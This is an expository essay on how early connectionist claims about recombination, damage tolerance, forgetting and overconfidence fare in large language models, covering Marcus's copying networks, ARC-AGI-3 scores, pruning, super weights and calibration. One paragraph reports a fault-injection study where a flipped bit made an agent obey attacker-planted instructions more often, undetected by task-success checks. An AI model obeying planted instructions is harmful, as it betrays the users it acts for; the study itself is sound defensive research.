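The psychologist Gary Marcus shifted the dispute from what networks can represent to what they can learn. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained networks with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When the training set contained all 1,024 possible numbers, the networks learned the task. Marcus then trained them only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and tested them on odd ones. Given a row of 1s, they copied every digit except the last, which they turned into a 0. People who saw a five-digit version of the problem consistently answered 11111.

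The formula for changing weights explains the failure. For a connection into an output unit, backpropagation computes

weight change = step size × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × activation of the sending unit.

The rightmost output unit has a target of 0 for every even number. If its output is 0.3, the step size is 0.5 and a hidden unit that feeds it has an activation of 0.8, the weight between them changes by 0.5 × (−0.3) × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about −0.025. Every other change to this unit's incoming weights is also negative, so training pushes its output toward 0 whatever the input. The other nine output units learn to copy, but their progress can't help the tenth because the formula doesn't include any other output unit.

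The rightmost input unit has a separate problem. Its activation is 0 throughout training, and the formula for updating its outgoing weights also multiplies by that activation, so the weights keep their random initial values. When an odd number turns this unit on, it sends an arbitrary signal through the hidden layer to an output unit that has only learned to stay off.

Marcus objected that people generalize differently from the network, and that more experience wouldn't remove the difference. He did not call the network's answer a mistake in any absolute sense, since the last digit had been 0 in every example. A network trained to complete sentences like "a rose is a rose" for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. In another experiment, Marcus first trained the copying network on all ten digits, so that every unit was familiar, and then taught it to reverse the digits of even numbers.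 It failed to reverse odd ones, so experience with a unit in one task had not carried over to the other.

This claim bears more directly on scale than the other early claims about new combinations, because large models differ from Marcus's networks mainly in how much training they have had. But the result holds only for networks that train each connection independently and represent a new item with a new unit. Language models mostly avoid both conditions. They split an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into familiar tokens, so the output units they need have already been trained. A token that never occurred in the training text would still cause the same failure.

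Language models also apply the same weights at every position in a text. Most are transformers, which use an operation called attention to carry information forward from earlier positions, whatever tokens those positions hold. Marcus had considered a similar device, which passes a number's digits one at a time through a single copying connection and can copy any number, odd or even. He classed it as an implementation of a symbolic program ("repeat for each digit: copy it"), so under the 1998 rules, success by such a network would not count against the critics.

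### Tests of recombination and of longer sequences

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested recombination in 2018 with SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network translates into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes two jumps. *CompoST* (2025), a benchmark for how language models interpret questions, reports that their networks succeeded only when the test commands closely resembled the training commands. A network that had learned "walk twice" and many similar phrases, but had seen "jump" only by itself, almost always got "jump twice" wrong. These networks were recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and carried a summary forward. Later tests found similar weaknesses in other designs, including BERT, an early transformer from Google.

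In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a small transformer could learn to combine familiar words in new ways. They trained it on a long series of tiny invented languages in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so memorizing them didn't help and the network had to learn how to combine words. It then interpreted new combinations about as well as people did. It also passed SCAN's recombination tests, but it still failed when the correct answer was a longer sequence than any in training. The network had no built-in symbols, so practice at combining was a candidate for the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for, at least for recombination.

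Making very small networks larger seems to do little by itself to help them handle new combinations. *COGITAO* (2025), a paper presenting a set of visual reasoning problems, compared models with 1, 5 and 25 million weights, each trained on 100,000 examples. The larger models were no better at new combinations of familiar operations. The comparison was a response to Redhardt and colleagues' suggestion that scaling would help, but models with 25 million weights are too small to refute it.

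Comparisons among language models show gains with size. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trained special input tokens that each make a model's answers follow one behavior, along with a token for combining them. After training only on pairs of behaviors, a model with 8 billion weights followed three at once in 59.5% of cases, and one with 14 billion did so in 68.0%. With ordinary written instructions, the rate rose by a similar amount, from 52.1% to 61.4%. The order of the behaviors should make no difference, but it affected the results. When tokens and instructions were used together, results varied with order by 18.6% at 4 billion weights and by 6.2% at 14 billion. Adding triples to the 14-billion model's training lowered its score on triples to 63.9%. The paper takes this as a sign that the model had already learned a general way to combine behaviors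 from pairs, though it isn't obvious why more examples should damage a general ability.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) offers the most informative comparison because it covers a range of model sizes and tests new combinations separately from longer problems. It fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights on single steps and on 100 two-step combinations, then tested them on held-out problems of two, three and four steps. A problem counted as solved if any of the model's 64 attempts was correct.

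| Steps in the problem | 4 billion weights | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (new combinations) | 17.0% | 20.4% | 25.4% |
| Three (deeper than any example) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Four (deeper than any example) | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

Larger models recombined better, and the 8-billion-parameter model's lead over the 4-billion-parameter one grew as the number of two-step examples rose from 25 to 250. Size made almost no difference on deeper problems. Accuracy on four-step problems rose from 1.0% to 2.4%, a difference of seven problems out of 500, and each model was trained only once. Models of every size stayed at or near chance when fine-tuned on single steps alone or on random two-step examples. For models of this size, the claim weakened with scale for recombination but still held for extension to deeper problems.

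### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet devised and the organization ARC Prize runs, consist of problems that nobody can solve by recalling the answer. The first two versions use visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the third as turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1% when ARC Prize released this version in March 2026.

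By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the standard setup. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November. In a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that this score also came from the adapted setup.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of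 one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it kept its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard setup.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fair way to compare companies, and OpenAI replies that every benchmark measures a model together with its surroundings. The adapted score is legitimate evidence about whether networks can handle new combinations, because the extra memory holds only what the model itself has seen and worked out about the game. Both setups use the same weights, so the missing 30 points can't be due to the trained network being unable to combine ideas.

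Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a network could gain memory only by gaining units, which would change its program. A language model gains memory without changing its weights, by writing text and reading it back. Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference failed because it left out networks that use their own output as a scratchpad, although that arrangement resembles the separation of program and memory that the two recommended.

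The scores are strong evidence of recombination. GPT-6 Astra found the rules of unfamiliar games and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The scores are weaker evidence of systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, which concerns whether a system that can handle one combination can also handle its matched counterpart. A direct test would take a game that a model can solve, swap the roles of two objects, and check whether the model can still solve it. A model with an overall score of 70% may or may not have gaps of this kind, since the levels it failed may just be harder. A score of 100% rules out such gaps only in the games that ARC Prize chose, all of which people can solve.

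A model can do well on one kind of novel problem and poorly on another. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. It lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and 5.81%. These models differ from Astra in both training and size, so these scores can't establish which of those factors explains the difference.

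### Coverage or symbols

These successes may be due to the training data. Large models may have already seen nearly all the combinations, and may do no better than the SCAN networks at ones they haven't seen. The two-step experiment with Qwen3 gives this some support, because size didn't help until the models had real examples of combining. The explanation also fits Marcus's account, in which networks can often generalize when every feature of a new case has appeared in training for the same task.

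The ARC results are hard to explain by saying that the training data already covered the test tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the organization reports top scores only on tasks it withholds from the public, to limit the chance that models have trained on them. Faisal reports that the winning score on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 91.25% in the 2026 contest, up from 24.03% the year before. Developers can practice on public puzzles of the same style, and pretraining text surely contains many descriptions of games with keys, doors and moving blocks. So the data probably include the ingredients of the withheld tasks and many ways of combining them, but not the particular combinations tested. This weaker kind of coverage doesn't make the early prediction right, because people also learn to combine from examples, and the critics had said that this sort of training would leave arbitrary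 gaps.

The critics accept the success but argue that it supports their view. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, who ran the 1998 experiment, calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for systems that build symbolic models of the world.

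Other successful systems rely on symbols even more explicitly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. For the puzzles, it writes and tests programs. For the games, it keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, and its weights did not change in response to the test games. ARC Prize gave its first milestone award of 2026 to an entry that turns each game into Python variables and plays by running code. Both systems use programming languages, which provide the variables and exact copying that Marcus's network lacked.

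These symbols are in Astra's written notes, however, and the critics' claim was about the network itself. A person solving an equation on paper also manipulates written symbols, and that doesn't settle what the brain is doing. The network still has to select which rule to write down and which variable to use for a new game, using weights that nobody arranged into a symbol system. Marcus set a demanding standard in 1998, under which a network implements a symbolic program if it makes the same predictions as the program and its internal states correspond to the program's states. Astra's notes are outputs, so they don't meet the second condition. Marcus concedes that outsiders know little about how the model works.

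Whether large networks contain symbol-like machinery is therefore undecided, and the answer would matter more to the theory of mind than to reliability. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted from the start that a network could implement a symbol system, so no success by a network can refute them on that point. The practical warning was that ordinary training would not produce systematic behavior unless someone built the machinery in. Between 2018 and 2026, that warning stopped holding for recombination in the largest models, although transformers have a built-in copying operation that earlier networks lacked. The Qwen3 results suggest that the warning still holds for rules that must apply far beyond the training examples, and success on games that people can finish does not test this.

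Smolensky expected networks to mostly follow rules and sometimes depart from them, and whether he was right also remains open. Marcus now considers the robustness of Astra's symbolic models "THE key question", which concerns how often such departures occur.

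## Claims about damage and about forgetting

A trained network spreads what it has learned over many weights, and each weight helps to store many things. Early builders therefore promised that a network would survive damage, because it would not depend on any single weight. Learning something new also changes weights that old knowledge depends on, so early critics warned that a network would forget.

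### Graceful degradation

In the 1986 Parallel Distributed Processing volumes, Rumelhart and McClelland expected a network's performance to worsen gradually as it lost units, with no critical point at which it broke down. They called this graceful degradation, and they had in mind the brain, which keeps working as neurons die.

The argument rests on how a unit adds up its inputs. If 100 connections each contribute 0.1 to a total of 10, losing one leaves 9.9, and the unit's activation hardly changes. Small errors also tend to cancel. If rounding shifts each of 10,000 contributions by about 0.01 in a random direction, the total typically moves by about 1 (0.01 × √10,000), rather than the 100 it would move if every shift were in the same direction. The first calculation assumes contributions of similar size. If one connection supplies 9 of the 10, losing it leaves only 1, and backpropagation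 does not prevent such a connection from forming.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla put the idea to practical use in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), an early work on pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network. They needed to know which weights they could delete cheaply. At the end of training the error is near a minimum, so a tiny change to a weight barely alters it. The effect of a larger change depends on the curvature h, which measures how sharply the error rises on either side of the minimum. Deleting a weight changes it by its full value w, so

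estimated increase in error = ½ × h × w².

A weight of 0.1 scores 0.01 if the curvature is 2, but 1 if the curvature is 200, so a small weight can matter a lot. Le Cun and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring weights from a digit reader with about 2,600 adjustable weights and retrained the rest. They could remove more than half of the weights without making the network worse. This supports the promise only in part, because they chose the weights least likely to matter and retraining let the remaining weights compensate.

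### Pruning and rounding large models

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. To shrink these models, researchers often remove whole experts. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) did this to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights. At one setting, the pruned model scored 61.4% on coding problems, compared with 60.6% for the full model.

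*You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) kept all the experts of a similar model but had the router use fewer than the usual eight per token:

| Experts per token | Average of 11 tests | School math (GSM8K) | Competition math (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.5 | 94.4 | 74.1 |
| 6 | 66.8 | 95.0 | 72.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 93.3 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 53.0 | 88.5 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.0 |

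Going from eight experts to six lowered scores by less than a point on average, while going from three to two lowered them by 30. Researchers in 1986 expected a gradual decline, though none promised that a network would work well with a quarter of its usual parts. *PIP* (2025) found that performance also declined faster as more layers were removed from OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta. Perplexity rose from 16.9 to 20.4 with 12.5% of layers removed, and to 98.9 with 29.2% removed.

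Averages can also hide which knowledge a model has lost. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) compared five ways of choosing 10% of the experts to delete from a model with 122 billion weights. The average score fell from 46.8 to between 43.2 and 45.0, depending on the method. The score on PopQA, which tests facts about particular people and things, fell from 30.2 to between 16.2 and 21.4. Four of the five methods lowered the score on school math by at most about two points. A plausible reason is that many experts contribute to a common skill, while an obscure fact may depend on only a few.

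Rounding changes every weight slightly instead of removing some, and large models tolerate it well. OpenAI stored more than 90% of the weights of its gpt-oss models (2025) in about four bits each, though it included the rounding in later training so the models could adapt. Some weights tolerate rounding less well than others. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) found that most weights have very little influence on a language model's performance and a small subset has a great deal, so its method stores that subset at higher precision.

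### Random faults

Hardware faults test the prediction about damage better than pruning does, because they occur at random. They can also do more harm than deleting a weight. A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, some of which encode its order of magnitude. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the most significant of these turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. Average accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any of 13 tasks, and often by less than one. Part of this resilience came from depth, which the simple argument about adding up many inputs leaves out. When the fault corrupted an activation in an early or middle layer, later layers largely corrected it, but accuracy dropped when the fault was in the last three or four layers.

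A small average loss can consist of many harmless faults and a few disastrous ones. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) ran 500 trials on a model with 125 million weights, flipping a small random fraction of its bits each time. Most trials left perplexity near normal, but 26 sent it above 100. In representative cases, flipping just one of those bits reproduced the collapse.

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in larger models acting as agents. They flipped two bits of one random weight per run. On smart-home commands, the accuracy of a model with 27 billion weights fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. On a multi-step benchmark, between 1.3% and 11.3% of runs, depending on the model, ended with the agent repeating one token until it reached the output limit. None of those runs recovered, but agents sometimes recovered from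 badly formed commands by trying again when nothing happened.

One fault raised the rate at which the model obeyed instructions planted by an attacker from 31% to 43%, while the model's success at ordinary tasks went from 56% to 58%, so a check of task success alone would have missed it. Rubey and colleagues selected this fault because it had already caused the model to obey a planted instruction once, so it isn't typical.

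Larger models seem to withstand more faults. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) reports that after 5,000 bit flips, a model with 70 billion weights kept an accuracy of 58.4%, while one with 1.5 billion fell to 4.8%. But 5,000 flips affect a 47 times smaller share of the larger model, so this comparison doesn't show that large models better tolerate the same proportion of damage.

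### Super weights

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest counterexample to graceful degradation. Zeroing a single weight in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights, lowered its average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. Deleting the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

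This "super weight" is in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large activation, producing an enormous one that persists through the remaining layers whatever the prompt. Among other effects, the weight lowers the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous activation by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost quality, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

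Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they listed, including three in a Llama model with 30 billion weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. In one of them, OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Apparently, a model that can no longer write can still rank four given answers fairly well.

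Subramanian and colleagues found no effect when they deleted the largest weights in five other models, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But Yu's group located super weights by the activations they produce, and Llama-7B's super weight is not its largest weight. Size alone is a poor guide to a weight's importance, as the *Optimal Brain Damage* formula implies, so the five models may have super weights that the search missed.

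A small test reported on a company blog provides better evidence that some models lack super weights. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, adapted Yu's method to four mixture-of-experts models, and only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text. Wesel suggests that training most such models to share work evenly among experts prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable, but did not test this. Qwen3's three super weights were in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) had identified as critical. Removing those experts made the model repeat itself and lose its ability to reason. Removing the corresponding experts from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, had the same effect.

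Graceful degradation therefore holds for most damage to large models, but the stronger claim that no single part is critical is false for several widely used models. A random fault is very unlikely to hit one particular critical weight among seven billion. Such weights matter more to someone who rounds or prunes a model without checking for them, or who wants to sabotage it.

### Why new learning overwrites old

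In 1989, the cognitive psychologists McCloskey and Cohen warned that training a network on new material could disrupt what it had already learned, a problem they called catastrophic interference. They trained a network on the 17 "ones" addition facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, following the order a child might learn them at school. After a single pass through the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones reliably. At first, its answers got worse even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belong to both sets.

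A simplified output unit illustrates the cause. It should output 1 when the answer is 5 and 0 otherwise, and it adds up weighted signals from input units for the digits 4, 1 and 2. Suppose training on 4 + 1 has set the three weights to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The unit then correctly outputs 1 for 4 + 1.

Next the network trains on 4 + 2, for which the output should be 0 but is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, training lowers the weights from both active inputs by 0.25, and the output for 4 + 2 becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. But the output for 4 + 1 is now 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Both facts use the weight from the digit 4, so correcting the output for 4 + 2 has damaged the output for 4 + 1. The training program doesn't detect this because 4 + 1 is no longer among its examples.

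The unit can store both facts, since weights of 1/3, 2/3 and −1/3 would get both right. Alternating between the two examples moves the weights toward these values. One more step on each reduces the error on 4 + 1 from 0.25 to about 0.06, and further rounds bring it toward zero. The forgetting in this example therefore comes from the order of training, not from a lack of capacity.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau also warned that a long straight stretch of road would make the driving network ALVINN "forget" how to drive on curves and learn to always steer straight ahead. To prevent this, he kept ALVINN's buffer of training images varied. Each new camera image and its shifted copies replaced 15 older images. Ten of those were the images on which the network made the smallest errors, so that easy, frequent scenes such as straight road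 did not fill the buffer. The program chose the other five at random, so that images recorded while the driver was steering badly did not build up.

Storing old examples isn't always possible. In 1995 the psychologist Anthony Robins proposed feeding random inputs to a trained network, recording its outputs, and mixing these pairs into the new training data in place of the old examples.

### Forgetting in larger models

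In *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022), Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer trained image classifiers on one set of categories and then on another. Larger models forgot less, but only if they had been pretrained on a large and varied collection of images. Models trained from scratch did not benefit from size in this way.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) came close to repeating McCloskey and Cohen's experiment with a modern architecture. They trained a transformer with 2 million weights on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting digits, and a second kind of addition. Its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. They then tried a version of Robins's remedy. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks, and mixing these into training eliminated the forgetting.

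Marek and colleagues also found a limit to this remedy. They pretrained two models with 6 million weights each, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. Then they trained both on Spanish, penalizing changes to each model's predictions on text it had generated. The first model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The second had little capacity left and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

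Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, although replaying old material helped more than size did. In these results, more weights reduced forgetting and more training data increased it. Developers who train a small model on a huge amount of text to make it cheap to run therefore also make it harder to update. Ramasesh and colleagues had earlier found that more pretraining data reduced forgetting, perhaps because their models still had plenty of unused capacity.

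*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, calls forgetting "the central obstacle" and describes it as worse at the scale of large language models. The reason it gives is that some older remedies record how important every weight is, which is impractical with billions of weights. This makes large models harder to protect from forgetting, but it is consistent with the evidence that they forget less when no remedy is used.

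The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In separate experiments, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Some copies learned by fine-tuning on worked answers and others by reinforcement learning. At equal skill on the new task, the fine-tuned copies had lost much more of their performance on unrelated tests than the others, which had lost almost none.

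To find out why, they trained a small network to label images of handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even one. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever acceptable label the network already tends to give, so its predictions need not change much. Fine-tuning on labels that someone else picked may force the network to output "4" where it would have output "8", which changes many weights for no benefit.

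Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change by the KL divergence, which grows as a model's probabilities move away from their original values. A curve based on this number alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. When they fine-tuned the small network on the acceptable labels closest to its own predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore reduces forgetting by keeping the model close to the original, and other methods can do the same.

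The warning about forgetting held up, since ordinary training on new material alone still overwrites old knowledge. Larger models and pretrained models forget less, but the most effective remedy is still to mix in old examples, as Pomerleau did.

### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

McCloskey and Cohen judged forgetting by a network's answers, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on facts about two groups of fictitious people, A and B, and then only on facts about new people, with answers that resembled those for group B. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, although the training data no longer included group A. Recall later declined slowly.

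The proposed explanation comes from a simplified network. All the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, so early training pushes the internal representation of every person, old or new, toward that part. This hides the facts about group A without scrambling them, and most of the correct answers still rank first among the answers in their own part of the vocabulary. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shared push interferes with those too, so training reverses it and the old facts reappear. The slow decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and do not reverse. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight change brought back old facts.

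Damage to a network can be partly reversible in the same way. In the 1986 volumes, Hinton and Sejnowski damaged a network that had learned to associate words with meanings. Retraining it on most of the words also improved its performance on the few they left out.

Some forgetting is harder to undo. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during further training and traced most of the forgetting to the output weights of tokens that rarely occur in the new text. The likely cause is that a token that never occurs always has a target of zero, the same problem that made Marcus's copying network fail on odd numbers. A small change to the training procedure prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights; training was unstable in the eighth. Repairing the same output weights after training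 recovered less than 5%.

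## The claim that networks are overconfident where data are sparse

Many neural networks sort inputs into classes and give each class a number between 0 and 1, which users naturally read as a probability. How far they can trust that number depends on why the answer is in doubt. A digit classifier may receive a scrawl that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9. A well-calibrated network then outputs about 50% for each, and in general it is right 80% of the time when its output is 80%. The classifier may also receive a 7 in a style that occurred only twice in its training data. Many settings of the weights fit those data equally well but give different outputs for this 7, so the doubt is about which weights are right. Or the input may not be a digit at all, such as a dog's paw print. Recognizing that it isn't a digit is called novelty detection, and a network can be well calibrated on digits and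 still fail completely at this.

### When outputs are true probabilities

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave the most hopeful result of the period. They showed that ordinary training pushes a network's outputs toward the true probabilities, although the training data contain only right answers, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose that a fraction p of all inputs that look exactly like X are 4s, and that the network's output for "4" on such an input is y. The average squared error is then

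p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = (y − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the network, so the error is lowest when y = p. If 70% of these inputs are 4s, an output of 0.7 gives an average error of 0.21, and an output of 1 gives 0.30. Most classifiers now use cross-entropy, an error measure based on the logarithm of the probability, which is also lowest on average when y = p.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a network large enough to represent the probabilities, and training that finds the minimum. It also assumes that each class is as common in use as it was in training, but Richard and Lippmann gave a correction for when it isn't. Suppose half the patients in the training data had a disease, but only 1% of the patients the network is used on have it. An output of 90% for the disease becomes 0.9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018, and the 10% for its absence becomes 0.1 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198, so the corrected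 probability of disease is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198), or about 8%. This handles one kind of distribution shift without retraining, as long as sick and healthy patients each look the same as they did in training.

In simulations with known probabilities, a network with 24 hidden units trained on 4,000 examples per class estimated those probabilities closely. Estimates were worse with 1,000 examples per class or with 4 hidden units. The estimates were least accurate for inputs that were improbable under every class, because mistakes there hardly affect the total error that training minimizes.

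High confidence far from the data can be correct, however. In one of these simulations, the three classes were side-by-side bell curves of equal width. An input far to the right almost certainly belongs to the rightmost class, so an output near 1 is correct there. The same confidence is an error if the classes have some other shape in the region without data, or if inputs that belong to none of the classes can occur.

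### MacKay's moderated outputs

MacKay's 1992 paper *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* argued that a single best-fitting network is typically "overconfident" away from its training data. Other weight settings that fit almost as well must produce similar outputs where there are many examples, but their outputs can differ elsewhere. MacKay proposed averaging the outputs of all plausible settings, with better-fitting settings counting more.

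Consider a network that answers yes or no. Its output is f(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the total that reaches the output unit, so a = 0 gives 50% and a = 4 gives 98%. Suppose that for a particular input the plausible weight settings produce different totals, which form a bell curve with mean a and variance s². The average output, which MacKay called the moderated output, is approximately

f(κa), with κ = 1/√(1 + πs²/8).

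The average of f over a bell curve has no simple formula, but f is very close to Φ(λa), an S-shaped curve whose average does have one. Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. At zero, f has slope 1/4 and Φ(λa) has slope λ/√(2π), so the slopes match if λ² = π/8. Φ(λa) is also the probability that a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/λ² falls below a. If a itself varies with variance s², the variances add up to 1/λ² + s², and the probability becomes Φ(a/√(1/λ² + s²)). This equals Φ(λκa) with κ = 1/√(1 + λ²s²), and replacing Φ(λκa) with f(κa) gives MacKay's formula.

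With a = 4 and s² = 16, the expression under the root is 1 + 2π, or about 7.28, so κ is about 0.37 and κa about 1.48. The output falls from 98% to about 81%. For an input where the plausible settings nearly agree, say with s² = 0.1, the output stays at 98%. An ordinary network gives 98% in both cases. Moderation never turns a yes into a no, because κ is always positive. It therefore helps mainly when the user can act on the confidence, for example by sending a doubtful case to a person.

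Computing s² requires knowing how tightly the data constrain each weight. Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, had already given an estimate for the variance of an output:

variance = sum over all weights of (sensitivity)² / (β × h).

The sensitivity is how fast the output changes with the weight, β expresses overall trust in the data, and h is the curvature of the error, which LeCun's group also used to decide which weights they could delete. A weight with low curvature can change without making the fit much worse, so the data only weakly constrain its value. A weight with a sensitivity of 2 adds 4 to the variance if βh is 1, but only 0.04 if βh is 100. Denker and LeCun conceded that β was hard to measure. Their formula and MacKay's both treat the plausible settings as one bell curve around the trained weights, so they leave out very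 different settings that may fit equally well.

As a simpler method, Denker and LeCun also proposed setting aside a "calibration" set of images, separate from the training and test sets, and recording the trained network's outputs on them. Their digit reader had about 400 inputs but only 10 outputs, so useful statistics were much easier to collect on the outputs. The outputs for 0s and 1s, for instance, formed separate clusters, while those for 3s and 5s were hard to tell apart.

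### Inputs that belong to no class

Averaging over weights still divides all the probability among the known classes. The dog's paw comes from Smieja and Mühlenbein's "dog-paw test", which Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, used to introduce the problem of spurious inputs. Linden and Kindermann had studied it in 1989 by running trained networks backward, a technique called network inversion. Inversion fixes the weights and applies the usual training step to the input instead:

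new input = old input − step size × the rate at which the error rises with that input,

where the error is the distance between the network's output and an output that the researcher has chosen, such as a confident "8". Linden (1992), in the Usenet post *Re: Network Inversion*, credited the first use of the method to Ronald Williams, who in 1986 inverted a network that pronounced English text.

Linden and Kindermann found patterns that looked completely random but their network classified as confidently as the best examples of real digits. Vasconcelos got similar results with networks trained on printed and handwritten characters from British envelopes. The inverted "digits" were badly deformed whether blank pixels had the value 0 or −1, so the choice between these values did not explain the deformation.

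The better explanation is geometric. Each unit in a standard network of the time divided the input space with a flat boundary, and training placed these boundaries between the classes, where they reduced errors. Enclosing a class would not have reduced errors further, so the region for "3" extended without limit on the side away from "5". Vasconcelos illustrated this with two clusters of points in a plane, accepting an answer only if one output exceeded the other by 0.65. The network rejected the points between the clusters and accepted nearly everything else, including the points farthest from any example. Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset (1995), in *Efficient Detection of Spurious Inputs for Improving the Robustness of MLP Networks*, called this the standard network's "inherent unreliability". Lee had earlier compared classifiers and found that those which compare an input with stored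 examples or cluster centers readily rejected random shapes.

Linden and Kindermann's remedy was negative training, which adds random patterns to the training set and teaches the network to reject them. It worked in Vasconcelos's two-dimensional example when the extra points surrounded both clusters. Surrounding the clusters is impossible in a space with several hundred dimensions, one for each pixel, and designers seldom know what spurious inputs to expect.

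Other researchers added a second model to judge how familiar an input was. Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, did this for a NASA antenna that tracked spacecraft. A network with 8 hidden units distinguished normal operation from three known faults, but thousands of rarer faults were possible, and Smyth wrote that such classifiers have "no built-in mechanism" for detecting new kinds of data. The second model estimated how densely the training data covered each region, and Bayes' rule then gave the probability of an unknown state:

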